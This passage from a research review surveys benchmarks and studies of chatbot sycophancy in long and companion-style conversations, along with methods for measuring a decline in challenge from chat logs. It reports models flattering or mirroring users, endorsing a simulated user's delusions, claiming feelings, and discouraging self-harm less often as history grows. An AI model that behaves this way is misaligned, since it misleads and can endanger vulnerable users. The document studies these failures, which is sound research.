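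| 4 | A friend has forwarded a message in which Mia calls her unbearable and admits inventing the excuse | 30 times | 3 to 1 (75%) |
| 5 | So all her other friends must hate her as well | No likelier | 3 to 1 (75%) |

The factor of 30 is made up, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. Someone who fears that she is disliked will insist and cry whether or not the fear is true, so a good companion is kind at turns 2 and 3 but still doubts that Mia hates her. It changes its mind at turn 4 because the forwarded message is evidence, and at turn 5 it points out that the message was only about Mia. A sycophantic companion agrees at turn 3 because she is upset, and agrees again at turn 5.

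At turn 4, the two companions would give the same opinion of Mia. A test that scored only that reply would give them the same score, and one that counted reversals would penalise both. A third companion that kept insisting after turn 4 that Mia probably liked the user would get full marks for persistence.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, built this distinction into their scoring. One rule requires a chatbot to keep a supported position when the user insists, shows distress or appeals to status, and another requires it to revise that position when given relevant facts or reasons. To test a simpler method, they applied SYCON-Bench's scoring to 55 conversations in which the user gives GPT-5.6-Luna valid new evidence partway through. SYCON-Bench's scoring counted 25 of the conversations as flips, but the FIGS judge found nothing wrong with 14 of those. SYCON-Bench's scoring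 also passed nine conversations in which the model accommodated the user throughout without changing sides.

The full benchmark has 500 five-turn scenarios about everyday matters such as work, health and relationships. A language model plays the user, following a plan but adapting to what the chatbot says. A judge gives each conversation one score for sycophancy and another for "calibrated validation", which covers whether the chatbot acknowledges what the user has shared, represents it accurately and leaves personal decisions to the user.

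With an ordinary system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the eight models' sycophancy rates ranged from 26% of the relevant scenarios for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 27%. Seven of the models failed on validation in at most 5.5% of scenarios, but Grok failed in 26%. Both kinds of failure were most common in conversations about family and friends and least common in those about science and technology. Ordinary users should not expect these rates, because the researchers drafted each scenario twice and preferred the version that a DeepSeek model had failed.

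Pulipaka and colleagues also report that sycophancy builds over the conversation, since 94% of the failures the judge cited came after the first reply. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because four of the five replies come after the first, so 80% of the failures would fall there even if they were spread evenly. The user's plan is also designed to add pressure as the conversation goes on.

Scoring sycophancy and validation separately reveals a side effect of trying to reduce sycophancy. When a prompt told Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its sycophancy rate fell from 64% to 7%, but it became colder, and its validation failures rose from 5.5% to 42%. A third prompt, which asked for both warmth and firmness, reduced sycophancy to 25% without making the model any colder, though the researchers had tuned that prompt by hand against their own rules.

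A benchmark that treats warmth as a sign of sycophancy would miss replies that are too cold. Pulipaka and colleagues had a model write 200 deliberately cold replies to people asking for personal advice. ELEPHANT, an earlier benchmark that counts acknowledging a user's feelings towards sycophancy, flagged only 2.5% of them on that measure, while the FIGS judge failed 56.5% of them on validation.

### A verdict on every reply

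*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 mostly contested topics, from the death penalty to the existence of God. In each five-turn conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who supported a claim, opposed it or was undecided. The user pressed the assistant for its opinion in half the conversations and simply argued in the other half.

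Many of these questions have no agreed answer, so a change of position isn't necessarily an error. The researchers looked for mirroring, or perspective sycophancy, in which the same model ends up agreeing with a supporter in one conversation and with an opponent in another. The median model mirrored users on 50% of topics when they asked for its opinion and on 79% when they argued. The behaviour is avoidable, since Claude Haiku 4.5 mirrored users on only 8% of topics when they argued, and Kimi K2 on 24%.

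Those figures come from the last reply alone. The researchers then judged every reply in 300 of the conversations and got complete results for 289. The model kept the same verdict throughout in only 31.5% of them. It moved from neutrality or refusal to agreeing with the claim under discussion in 26.6%, and from neutrality or refusal to rejecting it in 22.5%. Neither figure measures agreement with the user, who might have been on either side. In 44% of the conversations where the user took a side, the model didn't share the user's view at first but did by the end.

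| User's approach | Replies on the user's side at turn 1 | At turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the model's opinion | 22% | 71% |
| Argues without asking | 41% | 78% |

Unlike SPINE's cumulative rate, these percentages could have fallen, so they are better evidence of change within a conversation. But the user's pressure also grew as the conversation went on. When asking for an opinion, the simulated user began with an open question, told the model to pick a side at about turn 3 and pushed as hard as it could at turn 5. Undecided users applied the same pressure, and by turn 4, 96% of the replies to them took a position. Some of the movement towards opinionated users may therefore be due to the growing pressure to take any position at all. A version with the same mild pressure at every turn would show how much of the change remained.

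Models also responded to the quality of the argument, at least when they had a view to defend. Nogueira and colleagues picked cases in which a model had taken a side when talking to an undecided user, then had a simulated user argue the opposite. The model changed its position in 71% of these cases when Claude Opus 4.6 played the user, and in 59% when Sabiazinho-4, a much weaker model, did. Some sensitivity to good arguments is desirable in a companion, but Sabiazinho-4's success rate can't be explained by the merit of its arguments alone.

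### Rebuttals drawn from personal experience

A companion usually knows something about the person who is objecting. To test whether this matters, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave models an invented user profile of about 100 to 150 words, with details such as age, work and personality (*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*). In the first part of the study, nine models each wrote one reply with the profile and one without it, and an LLM judge compared the two.

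The profile generally made replies more emotionally validating, but its effect on disagreement varied. When users asked for personal advice, the profile made the models question the user's assumptions more. The judge found the personalised reply more accepting of the user's framing in only 27% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. In a debate, when the user said they strongly disagreed with the model's position, the judge found the personalised reply more open and less confident in 73% of pairs. Kelley and Riedl attribute this difference to the model's role, arguing that personal information helps an adviser diagnose the problem but makes a peer keener to get along.

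It is unclear how that would apply to a companion, because users treat it as both an adviser and a debate partner. The experiment also changed more than the model's role, since the advice and the debates used different questions and different measures. The advice was scored on whether the model accepted the user's framing, and the debates on hedged, tentative language, which a model can use while still disagreeing. The profile had no consistent effect on how models framed the problem or assigned blame in posts from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

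The second part lasted ten rounds, with Qwen3 235B playing both sides. In one set of conversations, one side defended a debating position. In the other, it tried to keep a user to a long-term goal, such as sticking to a budget, while the user argued for what they wanted immediately. Each round was judged separately, and the model yielded more as the rounds went by. In the debates, the odds that it had switched sides rose about 1.6-fold with each round.

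Adding the profile made no significant difference to either result. But the model abandoned both its debating position and the user's long-term goal significantly more often when the challenger was told to argue from invented personal experience, including family, feelings and what was at stake for them. Someone's life story can be relevant evidence about what will work for them, but it is weak evidence about whether biofuels are sustainable, one of the debate topics. The debating instructions let the defending model reconsider if it found an argument compelling, so not every switch was a failure. The tests also used only one model, arguing with itself, so other models may behave differently.

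### Two chatbots and no human

Disagreement can also fade when there is no human to please. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) paired language models for 20-turn debates on 20 topics, including school uniforms and the death penalty, with one model assigned to support a proposal and the other to oppose it. A judge scored how far each message agreed with the one before it, from −1 (outright rejection) to 1 (full endorsement), and how much of the message was rebuttal, from 0 to 1.

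| Average score | First three turns | Last three turns |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement (−1 to 1) | 0.279 | 0.688 |
| Rebuttal (0 to 1) | 0.157 | 0.061 |

Agreement rose for all six models that had separate figures, but by very different amounts. Grok 4.1 went from −0.12 to 0.36, while Nemotron went from 0.80 to 0.90. In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite began with mild compliments, and by the end their messages were almost entirely praise for each other's commitment.

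The models' opinions did not converge in the same way. Ko and Geiping gave each model a questionnaire about the topic after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral, but Grok kept a strong position throughout. So a model can stop contesting a claim without coming to agree with it. A companion's user would find it hard to tell the difference, since they see only the replies.

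A conversation between two models can show that rebuttal fades even without a lonely user, a growing friendship or a campaign of persuasion. The decline must come from the models, their instructions and the accumulated text, so imitation of earlier replies and persona drift remain possible causes. Such a test can't show how quickly rebuttal would fade with a person. Two agreeable models reinforce each other's agreeableness, whereas a person may stay angry, change the subject or end the conversation. The models may also have had fewer opportunities to challenge each other after fifteen turns on school uniforms.

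### Arguing is not confiding

None of these experiments tested a dedicated companion app, and most of the conversations were short. Someone could type SPINE's 25 one-sentence messages in well under an hour. The Character.AI sessions that Zhang and colleagues studied were longer on average, and the users returned for more sessions.

The larger problem is that the simulated users argue, and the tests measure whether the chatbot keeps its position. People often come to a companion to confide instead. A woman who mentions every week that another friend has let her down may never dispute anything the chatbot says, because it has never said anything she disagrees with. SPINE would have nothing to score in these conversations, though she may badly need a companion that raises doubts unprompted.

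FIGS comes closer, because its users disclose fears and hurts and its judge can fault a reply for flattery even when the model hasn't changed its position. But its sycophancy scenarios put the model under some kind of pressure, and Pulipaka and colleagues say the benchmark does not cover relationships spanning many sessions. Other researchers have simulated users in distress, who confide more than they argue. In all the tests described here, the model had no earlier chats with the user to draw on when the user objected.

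## The same question asked with and without a long history

In a scripted argument, the user often gets more insistent as the history gets longer, so it is hard to tell which of the two made the chatbot give way. Researchers can separate them by writing one message, sending it to a model with nothing before it, and then sending it again after a long history. The weights, the final message and usually the instructions are the same both times, so a consistent difference between the replies must come from the history. The effect of a history *H* on the reply to a message *m* is

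effect of *H* = *P*(challenge | *H*, *m*) − *P*(challenge | *m* alone).

A negative number means the history made a challenge less likely. Replies vary from one run to the next, so researchers need many messages or many replies to each.

Whether a model should change its answer because of a long history depends on what the history contains. Two weeks of questions about statistics homework have no bearing on whether the user was rude to a friend, so the model's opinion on that should stay the same. If the user has described signs of a mental illness, the model should answer differently.

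The history is also prerecorded, often with a different model. A model that would have objected at turn 3 is given a conversation in which the chatbot didn't object. This design can therefore show how a model responds to a given history, but not how the conversation would have gone if that model had been talking with the same user from the start.

### Two weeks of everyday chats

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected real chat histories from 38 students at American colleges. For two weeks, the students used the researchers' website to ask whatever they would normally ask a chatbot. The site ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept each student's queries in one continuous conversation. On average, each student sent 90 queries in total, on ten different days. The average history was 34,416 tokens, or about 25,000 words (a token is a word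 or part of a word), and lengths ranged from under 5,000 tokens to over 116,000.

To measure agreement sycophancy, the researchers chose ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had decided that the poster was in the wrong in all ten. ChatGPT rewrote the posts as general requests for advice that any student might send. In one, the user has asked a friend who cooks for them to wear a hairnet, and the friend is upset. GPT-4o labeled a reply sycophantic only if the reply didn't hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o's labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300 replies.

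Five models answered each request with no history and with three kinds of history:

- the student's real chats
- a memory profile of at most 20 sentences about the student's personality, distilled from those chats
- synthetic chats of the same length as the student's, made by joining together short ChatGPT-generated conversations about facts and writing tasks

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with synthetic chats | Change with the student's chats | Change with a memory profile |
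|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | (−1) | (+2) | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −9 | (+5) | (+3) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | (−6) |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |

The changes are in percentage points, and those in brackets were not statistically significant. Jain and colleagues report them as percentages, but they come from a regression that codes each reply as 0 or 1, so Gemini's 45% means a rise from 30% to about 75% of replies. Strictly, the estimates are for students who were neither men nor liberals, though gender and politics made no significant difference.

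The real chat histories had a fairly small effect on most models. They raised sycophancy by 12 points for Gemini and 4 for GPT 4.1 Mini, and had no clear effect on Claude or GPT 5.1. Llama's sycophancy rose by 25 points, but that figure is less reliable because some long histories made Llama produce gibberish, and the researchers had to drop 38% of its real histories and 55% of its synthetic ones.

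GPT 5.1 is the exception in the other direction, since synthetic chats made it more willing to find fault. Neither the real chats nor the profile changed its behaviour significantly, although a second version of the regression that pooled all the conditions found a significant rise of about 6 points with the profile.

The researchers tested perspective sycophancy by asking Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as abortion and taxes. Each student then read two explanations from the same model, one written with the student's history and one without it, and rated on a four-point scale how closely each matched their own politics.

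On average, the history made no significant difference to how much the models mirrored students' views. But the models did mirror students more when they had worked out what the students believed. Explanations written with the history scored between a quarter and half a point closer to a student's views when the student rated the model's guess at their politics as very accurate than when the model declined to guess. So a companion that has heard about a user's marriage but never about their politics may have little to mirror when asked about taxation.

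These long histories came from ordinary use of an assistant, not from a relationship with one. A topic analysis assigned only 45 of the roughly 3,400 queries, from six students, to emotional well-being and personal growth. Most of the rest concerned things like coursework, writing, money and food. The study shows that a long record of ordinary use can make an assistant less likely to tell a user that they were wrong, but it doesn't show what effect two weeks of confiding in the assistant would have.

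### What a stored profile adds

The memory profile had by far the largest effect on three of the five models, though it was only a tiny fraction of the length of the chats it summarised. This matters for companions because a profile can outlast the original messages by years.

However, the profile condition both replaced the chats with a summary and told the model to use the student's personality traits in its reply. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise may have had a larger effect than the information about the student.

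*Recalling Too Well*, which compares memory systems, varied the text that the model received (extracted memories or the full chat) independently of the prompt that introduced it.

| What the model received | How the prompt presented it | Sycophancy on science questions | On moral questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat | Minimal prompt | 1.5% | 12.6% |
| Full chat | As memories | 2.4% | 21.4% |
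| Extracted memories | As chat history | 3.2% | 20.0% |

Presenting an unaltered chat as "memories" was enough to raise sycophancy, and so was replacing it with extracted notes. The two effects were about equal on moral questions, but the notes had the larger effect on science questions. Part of the reason could be that objections were lost when the notes were extracted, which may also explain the difference between Zep and Mem0.

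In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested stored memories without a prior conversation. They put between 4 and 16 invented facts about a user into the model's instructions, roughly as the major assistants do with memories, then asked a question that didn't mention the user's beliefs. A good answer would have been the same for any user. A judge model scored how far the memories had distorted the answer towards the user's existing views. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 97% of the 200 test cases. Memories that invited the model to validate the user's identity produced the most sycophantic replies.

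That figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers used a search algorithm that kept altering the memories and questions to find combinations on which three target models failed. They then tested the most effective combinations on three more models, and people reviewed every case for realism. The result shows that nearly every model has this weakness and that plausible memories can trigger it.

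A second set of 200 cases tested whether models inappropriately used memories from one part of a user's life to answer questions about another, such as mentioning someone's schooling in an answer about their health. The median failure rate was 53%. A model could avoid both problems by ignoring all memories, so the benchmark also includes 100 questions that can be answered well only by using them. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on the two sets where using memories can do harm, while Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the questions that require them.

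### One delusional history at three depths

The histories in Jain and colleagues' study were largely unrelated to the final question. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) instead built a history that ought to change the answer.

In September 2025, one of the researchers spent 116 turns in ChatGPT playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The chatbot, then running on GPT-5 Instant, went along with this belief. In the first 50 turns, the conversation includes philosophical speculation, and the chatbot sometimes validates Lee's odd perceptions. By the end, the chatbot calls itself Anima and claims to be conscious, the two are keeping a log of evidence for the simulation, and Lee believes he can edit reality. The conversation is about 30,000 tokens, close to the average in Jain and colleagues' study.

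The researchers gave five models the same test messages with none of this history, with the first 50 turns, or with all 116. They presented Anima's replies to each model as its own. Twelve messages appeared with all three lengths of history. For example, Lee proposes to stop his psychiatric medication or hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist, or says that the chatbot is sending thoughts into his mind. Human raters, who didn't know which model had written a reply, scored it from 0 to 3 on four kinds of risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion as true, and four kinds of safe behaviour. One of the safe kinds, "reality testing", is a form of challenge that covers disputing the delusion or offering another explanation.

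The models fell into two groups. The first, made up of GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, scored high on risk and low on safety, and tended to get worse as the history grew. GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Gemini's rose from 0.90 to 2.08, and its score for reality testing fell from 1.75 to 0.25 within the first 50 turns. When Lee's message about transmitted thoughts came with no history, Gemini denied sending any, but after the full history it said that it had. Grok had less room to deteriorate because it already scored 1.65 for risk with no history, and its increase was just short of statistically significant.

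The average safety scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant instead rose over the first 50 turns, Claude's from 1.96 to 2.79 and GPT-5.2's from 1.71 to 2.71. With no history, GPT-5.2 sometimes treated Lee's claims as metaphor or philosophy. When Lee asked for experiments to test his simulation theory, it rejected the theory but suggested some perceptual tests that might disprove it. After 50 turns, it refused to design any experiments and told Lee that his interpretations were becoming fixed. After the full history, it quoted his remark that the chatbot was the only part of reality he was still certain of, and called this a red flag.

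This is the clearest evidence so far that a longer history can lead a model to challenge a user more. The two safer models treated Lee's earlier messages as grounds for concern. They also had to contradict what they had apparently been saying for 116 turns. Claude often did so by pausing the conversation, disowning the Anima persona and apologising for its part in building the delusion. A tendency to stay consistent with earlier replies evidently doesn't prevent a model from changing its position.

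Counting objections isn't enough, because Gemini often opposed what Lee wanted to do while accepting his reasons. After 50 turns, it urged him to keep taking his mood stabilisers, saying they protected his ability to record glitches in the simulation. In a few replies after the full history, Claude also told Lee that the awakening was real while warning him not to recruit followers.

These results come from a single history about a single delusion. The researchers collected only one reply for each combination of model, depth and message, though when they generated five more replies in each of two cases, the results were largely consistent. The raters knew how much history preceded each reply, which could have influenced their scores. The average scores after the full history also appear to include replies to three messages that the researchers sent only at that depth, one of them a veiled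 reference to suicide. Those extra messages may be why Claude's safety score was slightly lower after the full history than after 50 turns (2.47 against 2.79).

### Real conversations with more of the past restored

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, replaced the invented Lee with 18 real people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers extracted 589 histories of up to 20 messages each, totaling 12,591 messages, from these people's chat logs. In their replay test, each model receives the recorded conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. The researchers score and discard that reply, then return to the recording for the next test.

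A judge model, GPT-5.1, checked the replies for 16 behaviours, including endorsing a delusion, claiming to have feelings and discouraging self-harm. In earlier validation against human annotators, this kind of judging was 77.9% accurate.

With these short histories, the differences between developers resembled those that Nicholls and colleagues found. On the histories selected for delusional content, Grok 4.20 endorsed the delusion in 62% of its replies, GPT-4o in 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 32%, compared with 12% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 1% for GPT-5.4.

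The researchers then added earlier messages from the original conversation to the start of each history and tested GPT-5.4 again. It failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with up to 20 messages of history, and in 41.1% with 350 earlier messages added. With the longer history, it also produced more delusional content and discouraged violence less often.

Some of that increase may come from comparing different conversations. The researchers could add 350 messages only where the user had already exchanged that many, so the 41.1% comes from moments deep in very long conversations, while the 30.0% comes from all the moments. Even before that limit, there were only 40 self-harm histories, from six people. For delusional content and for discouraging violence, Moore and colleagues also ran a version that used the same histories at every depth.

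They also checked whether the model was simply imitating the chatbot's earlier bad replies, which are more numerous in a longer history. They fitted the equation

*y* = *α* + *β*<sub>d</sub>(*N*/100) + *β*<sub>p</sub>(*p*/0.1) + *ε*,

where *y* is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, *N* is the number of messages added, *p* is the share of earlier chatbot replies that showed the same behaviour, and *ε* is the remaining error. The coefficient *β*<sub>d</sub> is then the change in the behaviour's rate for every 100 added messages, when the share of earlier bad replies stays the same.

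| Type of behaviour | Change for every 100 added messages |
|---|---|
| Relationship claims (e.g. professing love or friendship) | about +6 points |
| Delusional content | about +4 points |
| Discouraging self-harm or violence | about −4 points |
| Sycophancy (e.g. praise, dismissing counterevidence) | no clear change |
| Facilitating self-harm or violence | no clear change |

Imitation of earlier replies is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the equation doesn't control for what the user wrote, and the added messages contain more of the user's beliefs, distress and affection, so *β*<sub>d</sub> measures the combined effect of length and that content.

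After several hundred extra messages, GPT-5.4 was less likely to try to talk someone out of hurting themselves, but its sycophancy didn't clearly change. This is a reason not to attribute every decline in safety to growing sycophancy.

### Why the two studies differ on newer models

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 became safer with more history in one study, and its successor GPT-5.4 became less safe in the other. The results don't strictly contradict, because they concern different models, and Moore and colleagues report no results on conversation depth for Claude. The studies also differ in ways that could produce opposite trends in the same model.

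The biggest difference between the studies may be the starting point. Nicholls and colleagues compared a long history with none. A model that sees only one strange message from Lee has little reason to think he is ill and can learn a great deal from the next 50 turns. GPT-5.2 made nearly all its gains over those turns and then levelled off. In *DelusionEval*, the shortest condition already includes up to 20 messages, which in many cases is enough to make the user's state obvious. Perhaps extra history helps a good model until it recognises the problem, then slowly weakens its response. Testing one model at 0, 20, 100 and 400 messages of the same conversation would show whether this happens.

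The material differs too. Lee's story escalates steadily and contains symptoms a psychiatrist would recognise, because the researchers based it on published cases and consulted psychiatrists who had treated similar patients. The real conversations in *DelusionEval* move between delusions and other subjects, including poems, novels and business ideas, so a warning sign may be hundreds of messages back among unrelated talk.

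How Moore and colleagues selected histories could also matter. They favoured ones that made sense without the earlier conversation, so that they could test them on their own. The messages they later restored were therefore less likely to contain facts the model needed. Lee's case is different because the history reveals how serious his messages are.

The scoring also differs. Nicholls and colleagues' raters gave credit for several kinds of help, including expressing concern and suggesting a doctor, while *DelusionEval* checks for one behaviour at a time and scores the reply to every user message in the history. A chatbot that urges someone to call a crisis line and then, two messages later, discusses their evening would pass on the first reply and fail on the second. In a longer history, it may have given that advice many times already and be less likely to repeat it. Some of the failures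 in the 41.1% could be milder ones like this, though failing to repeat the advice is still a risk when someone continues to talk about suicide.

Both studies sent the histories through the developers' programming interfaces, without a companion app's instructions or memory, so neither tested the products people use. When Moore and colleagues replayed the conversations through GPT-4o, the model behind most of the original replies, it produced delusional content in 50% of replies, compared with 86% in the logs. They had picked those conversations because the original replies were bad, so new replies would probably look better on average. But they think the missing instructions and memories may also explain some of the gap, in which case the test understates what happens in real chats.

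### Does length matter, or content?

Jain suggested in MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that the length of a chat history may sometimes matter more than its content, because synthetic chats that contained nothing about the students still made some models more sycophantic. For Gemini and GPT 4.1 Mini, the synthetic chats had nearly the same effect as the real ones.

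Other results from the same study weaken the case that length itself makes models more sycophantic. The memory profile was very short, yet it had the largest effect on three models. Synthetic chats made no difference to Claude and made GPT 5.1 less sycophantic, so length can't affect every model the same way. In the synthetic chats, an assistant obligingly answered request after request, and that content could itself encourage a model to keep obliging.

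A larger experiment at Meta supports the view that the content of the earlier text matters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 single messages, each designed to get a model to agree with an invented user. They sent these to 14 models, preceded by different kinds of text, and measured how often the model endorsed something it should have corrected or qualified. Agreeing with a valid claim didn't count against it. The model used to judge the replies matched human verdicts on about 92% of the examples used to check it.

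Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, more than anything else tested. Long analytical text with no personal content slightly lowered it, which suggests that length alone doesn't make models more agreeable.

Personal conversation also raised inappropriate agreement, even when the conversation was with a different invented user. A model can't be using someone else's history to tailor its reply to the current user's wishes. Personal conversation may instead make the model more accommodating in general, which would fit Lu and colleagues' finding that emotional conversations move models away from their usual assistant character.

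The 7-point rise is much smaller than the 45 points that Jain and colleagues found for Gemini. The studies used different models, questions and measures. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also report an average across all 14 models, which can hide large effects on a few of them.

What the chatbot said earlier seems to matter too. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment in which Prasad varied the length of the earlier conversation and whether it leaned towards agreement or correction, in 80,433 trials on six models. Length had a reliable effect only in smaller models, those that use fewer than about 20 to 24 billion of their weights for each word. The lean towards agreement or correction had a substantially larger effect.

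Nicholls and colleagues accept that their design can't separate the effect of a conversation's length from that of its content, because Lee's messages become more extreme as the conversation gets longer. They argue that the harm required a story that was both delusional and long enough. That is plausible, but they didn't compare it with a long, uneventful conversation.

To tell length and content apart, an experiment has to vary one while holding the other constant. Suppose the final message is always "Mia cancelled again, so I'm telling her we're finished." The researcher could put five histories in front of it:

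| History | Length | Turns about friendships |
|---|---|---|
| A. None | 0 turns | 0 |
| B. The user describes falling out with several friends | 10 turns | 10 |
| C. History B plus recipes and homework | 100 turns | 10 |
| D. Recipes and homework only | 100 turns | 0 |
| E. The user describes many more quarrels | 100 turns | 100 |

B and C contain the same information about the user's friendships, so any difference in the answers would come from length. C and D are equally long, so any difference there would come from the ten turns about friends. Comparing C with E would show whether the amount of personal conversation matters. The researcher would also need to vary where the ten turns appear in C, because a model may overlook facts that are far from the final message.

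The recipe exchanges also need to be written carefully, because if the chatbot calls every recipe a wonderful idea, the padding contains ninety examples of agreement. A second version of C and D, in which the chatbot corrects the user when the oven temperature is wrong, would show whether a habit of correcting small mistakes carries over to the question about Mia.

If a companion stopped objecting because the conversation was long, a user or developer could fix the problem by starting a new one. If the cause is what the history contains, a new conversation that opens with a summary of the old one could carry the problem over.

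## How to measure a change in challenge from chat logs

Chat logs are the most direct record of how a companion replied to a real person over weeks or months. They are harder to interpret than an experiment because nobody controlled the conditions. To find out whether the companion has become less likely to disagree, a researcher has to define what counts as a challenge, label the messages, check the labels, and compare each person's later conversations with their earlier ones.

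### Counting challenges per opportunity

To label messages, researchers first write codes, which define when to mark a message. A study of challenge needs one code for user messages that are opportunities for challenge and another for replies that challenge the user. In an invented example, a user sends 1,000 messages in each of two months, and the companion objects only to messages that are opportunities for challenge.

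| | First month | Third month |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 200 (20% of messages) | 100 (10% of messages) |
| Challenges | 80 | 40 |
| Challenges per reply | 8% | 4% |
| Challenges per opportunity | 40% | 40% |

The number of challenges halved because the user gave the companion half as much to object to, so counting only challenges would wrongly suggest that it had become half as willing to disagree. Counting only challenges can also miss a real decline in willingness. If opportunities had doubled to 400 while challenges stayed at 80, the companion would still have objected in 8% of its replies, but at only 20% of opportunities.

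Opportunities are harder to define than challenges, because someone has to decide what a well-informed, caring person would think of each message. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) offers a starting point. The researchers asked a model to judge an opinion or action described in a forum post, then sent it the same post as a user's message and compared the two answers. They coded stance separately from tone, so a reply that only validated the user's emotions counted as neither agreeing nor disagreeing.

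In a log study, a user's message could count as an opportunity for challenge if independent labellers found fault with it. The labellers should be people or several models, because the companion's own model would overlook any mistake it shared with the user. They also shouldn't see the companion's reply, since an objection can make the user's message look more objectionable.

Good codes for labelling messages take several drafts. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The team started with 53 codes and ended with 28 after three rounds of revision. In each round, they labelled messages by hand, compared their labels with a language model's, and revised the definitions. None of the 28 codes covers ordinary disagreement, though two cover discouraging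 self-harm and violence.

Each reply needs its own label for whether the chatbot challenged the user. In Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), a model read whole conversations and answered yes or no to whether Claude did "push back against or refuse to comply with" something. This question combines disagreement with refusal, and a single answer per conversation can't show whether the objections came early or late. Longer conversations are also more likely to get a yes, even if the chatbot objects at a constant rate, because they contain more replies.

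*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) has the same limitation for this purpose, because its eight ratings describe a whole conversation. But the conversations used to test it averaged ten exchanges, so a researcher could try applying it to successive ten-exchange blocks of a longer chat log.

### Checking the LLM judge

Labelling hundreds of thousands of messages by hand is impractical, so researchers use an LLM judge. Moore and colleagues used one that read each of 391,562 messages along with the three before it, and scored from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match. Three earlier messages are usually enough to recognise a disagreement, but they may be too few to recognise an opportunity to challenge the user. For example, when a user falls out with a friend for the fifth time, a judge that hasn't read about the other four will treat it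 as an ordinary quarrel.

To check the judge, people label a sample of messages without seeing its answers. The percentage of matching labels can be misleading when challenges are rare. If a person marks 10 of 100 replies as challenges, a judge that never marks anything will still agree on 90 of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

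where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected by chance, given how many replies each labeller marked. The judge that never marks anything gets a kappa of 0. A judge that marks ten replies, including six of the person's ten, agrees on 92 of the 100. Chance alone would produce agreement on 82, so kappa is 0.10 ÷ 0.18, or 0.56. Perfect agreement gives 1.

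Moore and colleagues' judge had a kappa of 0.566 against the majority view of three human raters. The raters agreed with one another only slightly better, at 0.613 on a version of kappa for more than two raters, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the codes themselves. Anthropic reports that people and Claude agreed 89.8% of the time on whether a conversation contained an objection or refusal, but gives no kappa. If only one in ten conversations did, a judge that always answered no would have done about as well.

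The sample used to check the labels also has to resemble the full data. Anthropic checked its labels on 100 conversations from users who had opted in to sharing them, for example by sending feedback or reporting a bug. Those conversations may contain more refusals than usual. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that if a judge's errors depend on the kind of content, error rates from a convenient sample will be wrong for the full data. A study of change over time should therefore check early and late conversations separately, because after six months a companion might object through a private joke that the judge doesn't understand.

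Even if the judge's error rates stay constant, they can hide much of a decline in challenge. Suppose the judge has a *sensitivity* of 80% (it catches 80% of real challenges) and a *specificity* of 95% (it correctly leaves 95% of other replies unmarked). If the true rate of challenge halves, the measured rate falls by less than half, because the judge still wrongly marks 5% of other replies as challenges.

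| True rate | Real challenges marked | False alarms | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 4.75% | 8.75% |
| 2.5% | 2% | 4.9% | 6.9% |

All figures are percentages of replies. The reported rate falls by only about a fifth, because most of the replies that the judge marks are false alarms, and those don't become rarer. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

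true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the earlier period, this gives (0.0875 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75, which is the true 5%. But the result is sensitive to small errors in the specificity. If the specificity were 94% instead of 95%, the same reported rates would give corrected rates of 3.7% and 1.2%, a fall of two thirds instead of a half. Hand-labelling 500 replies that contain no challenge would establish the specificity only to within about two percentage points.

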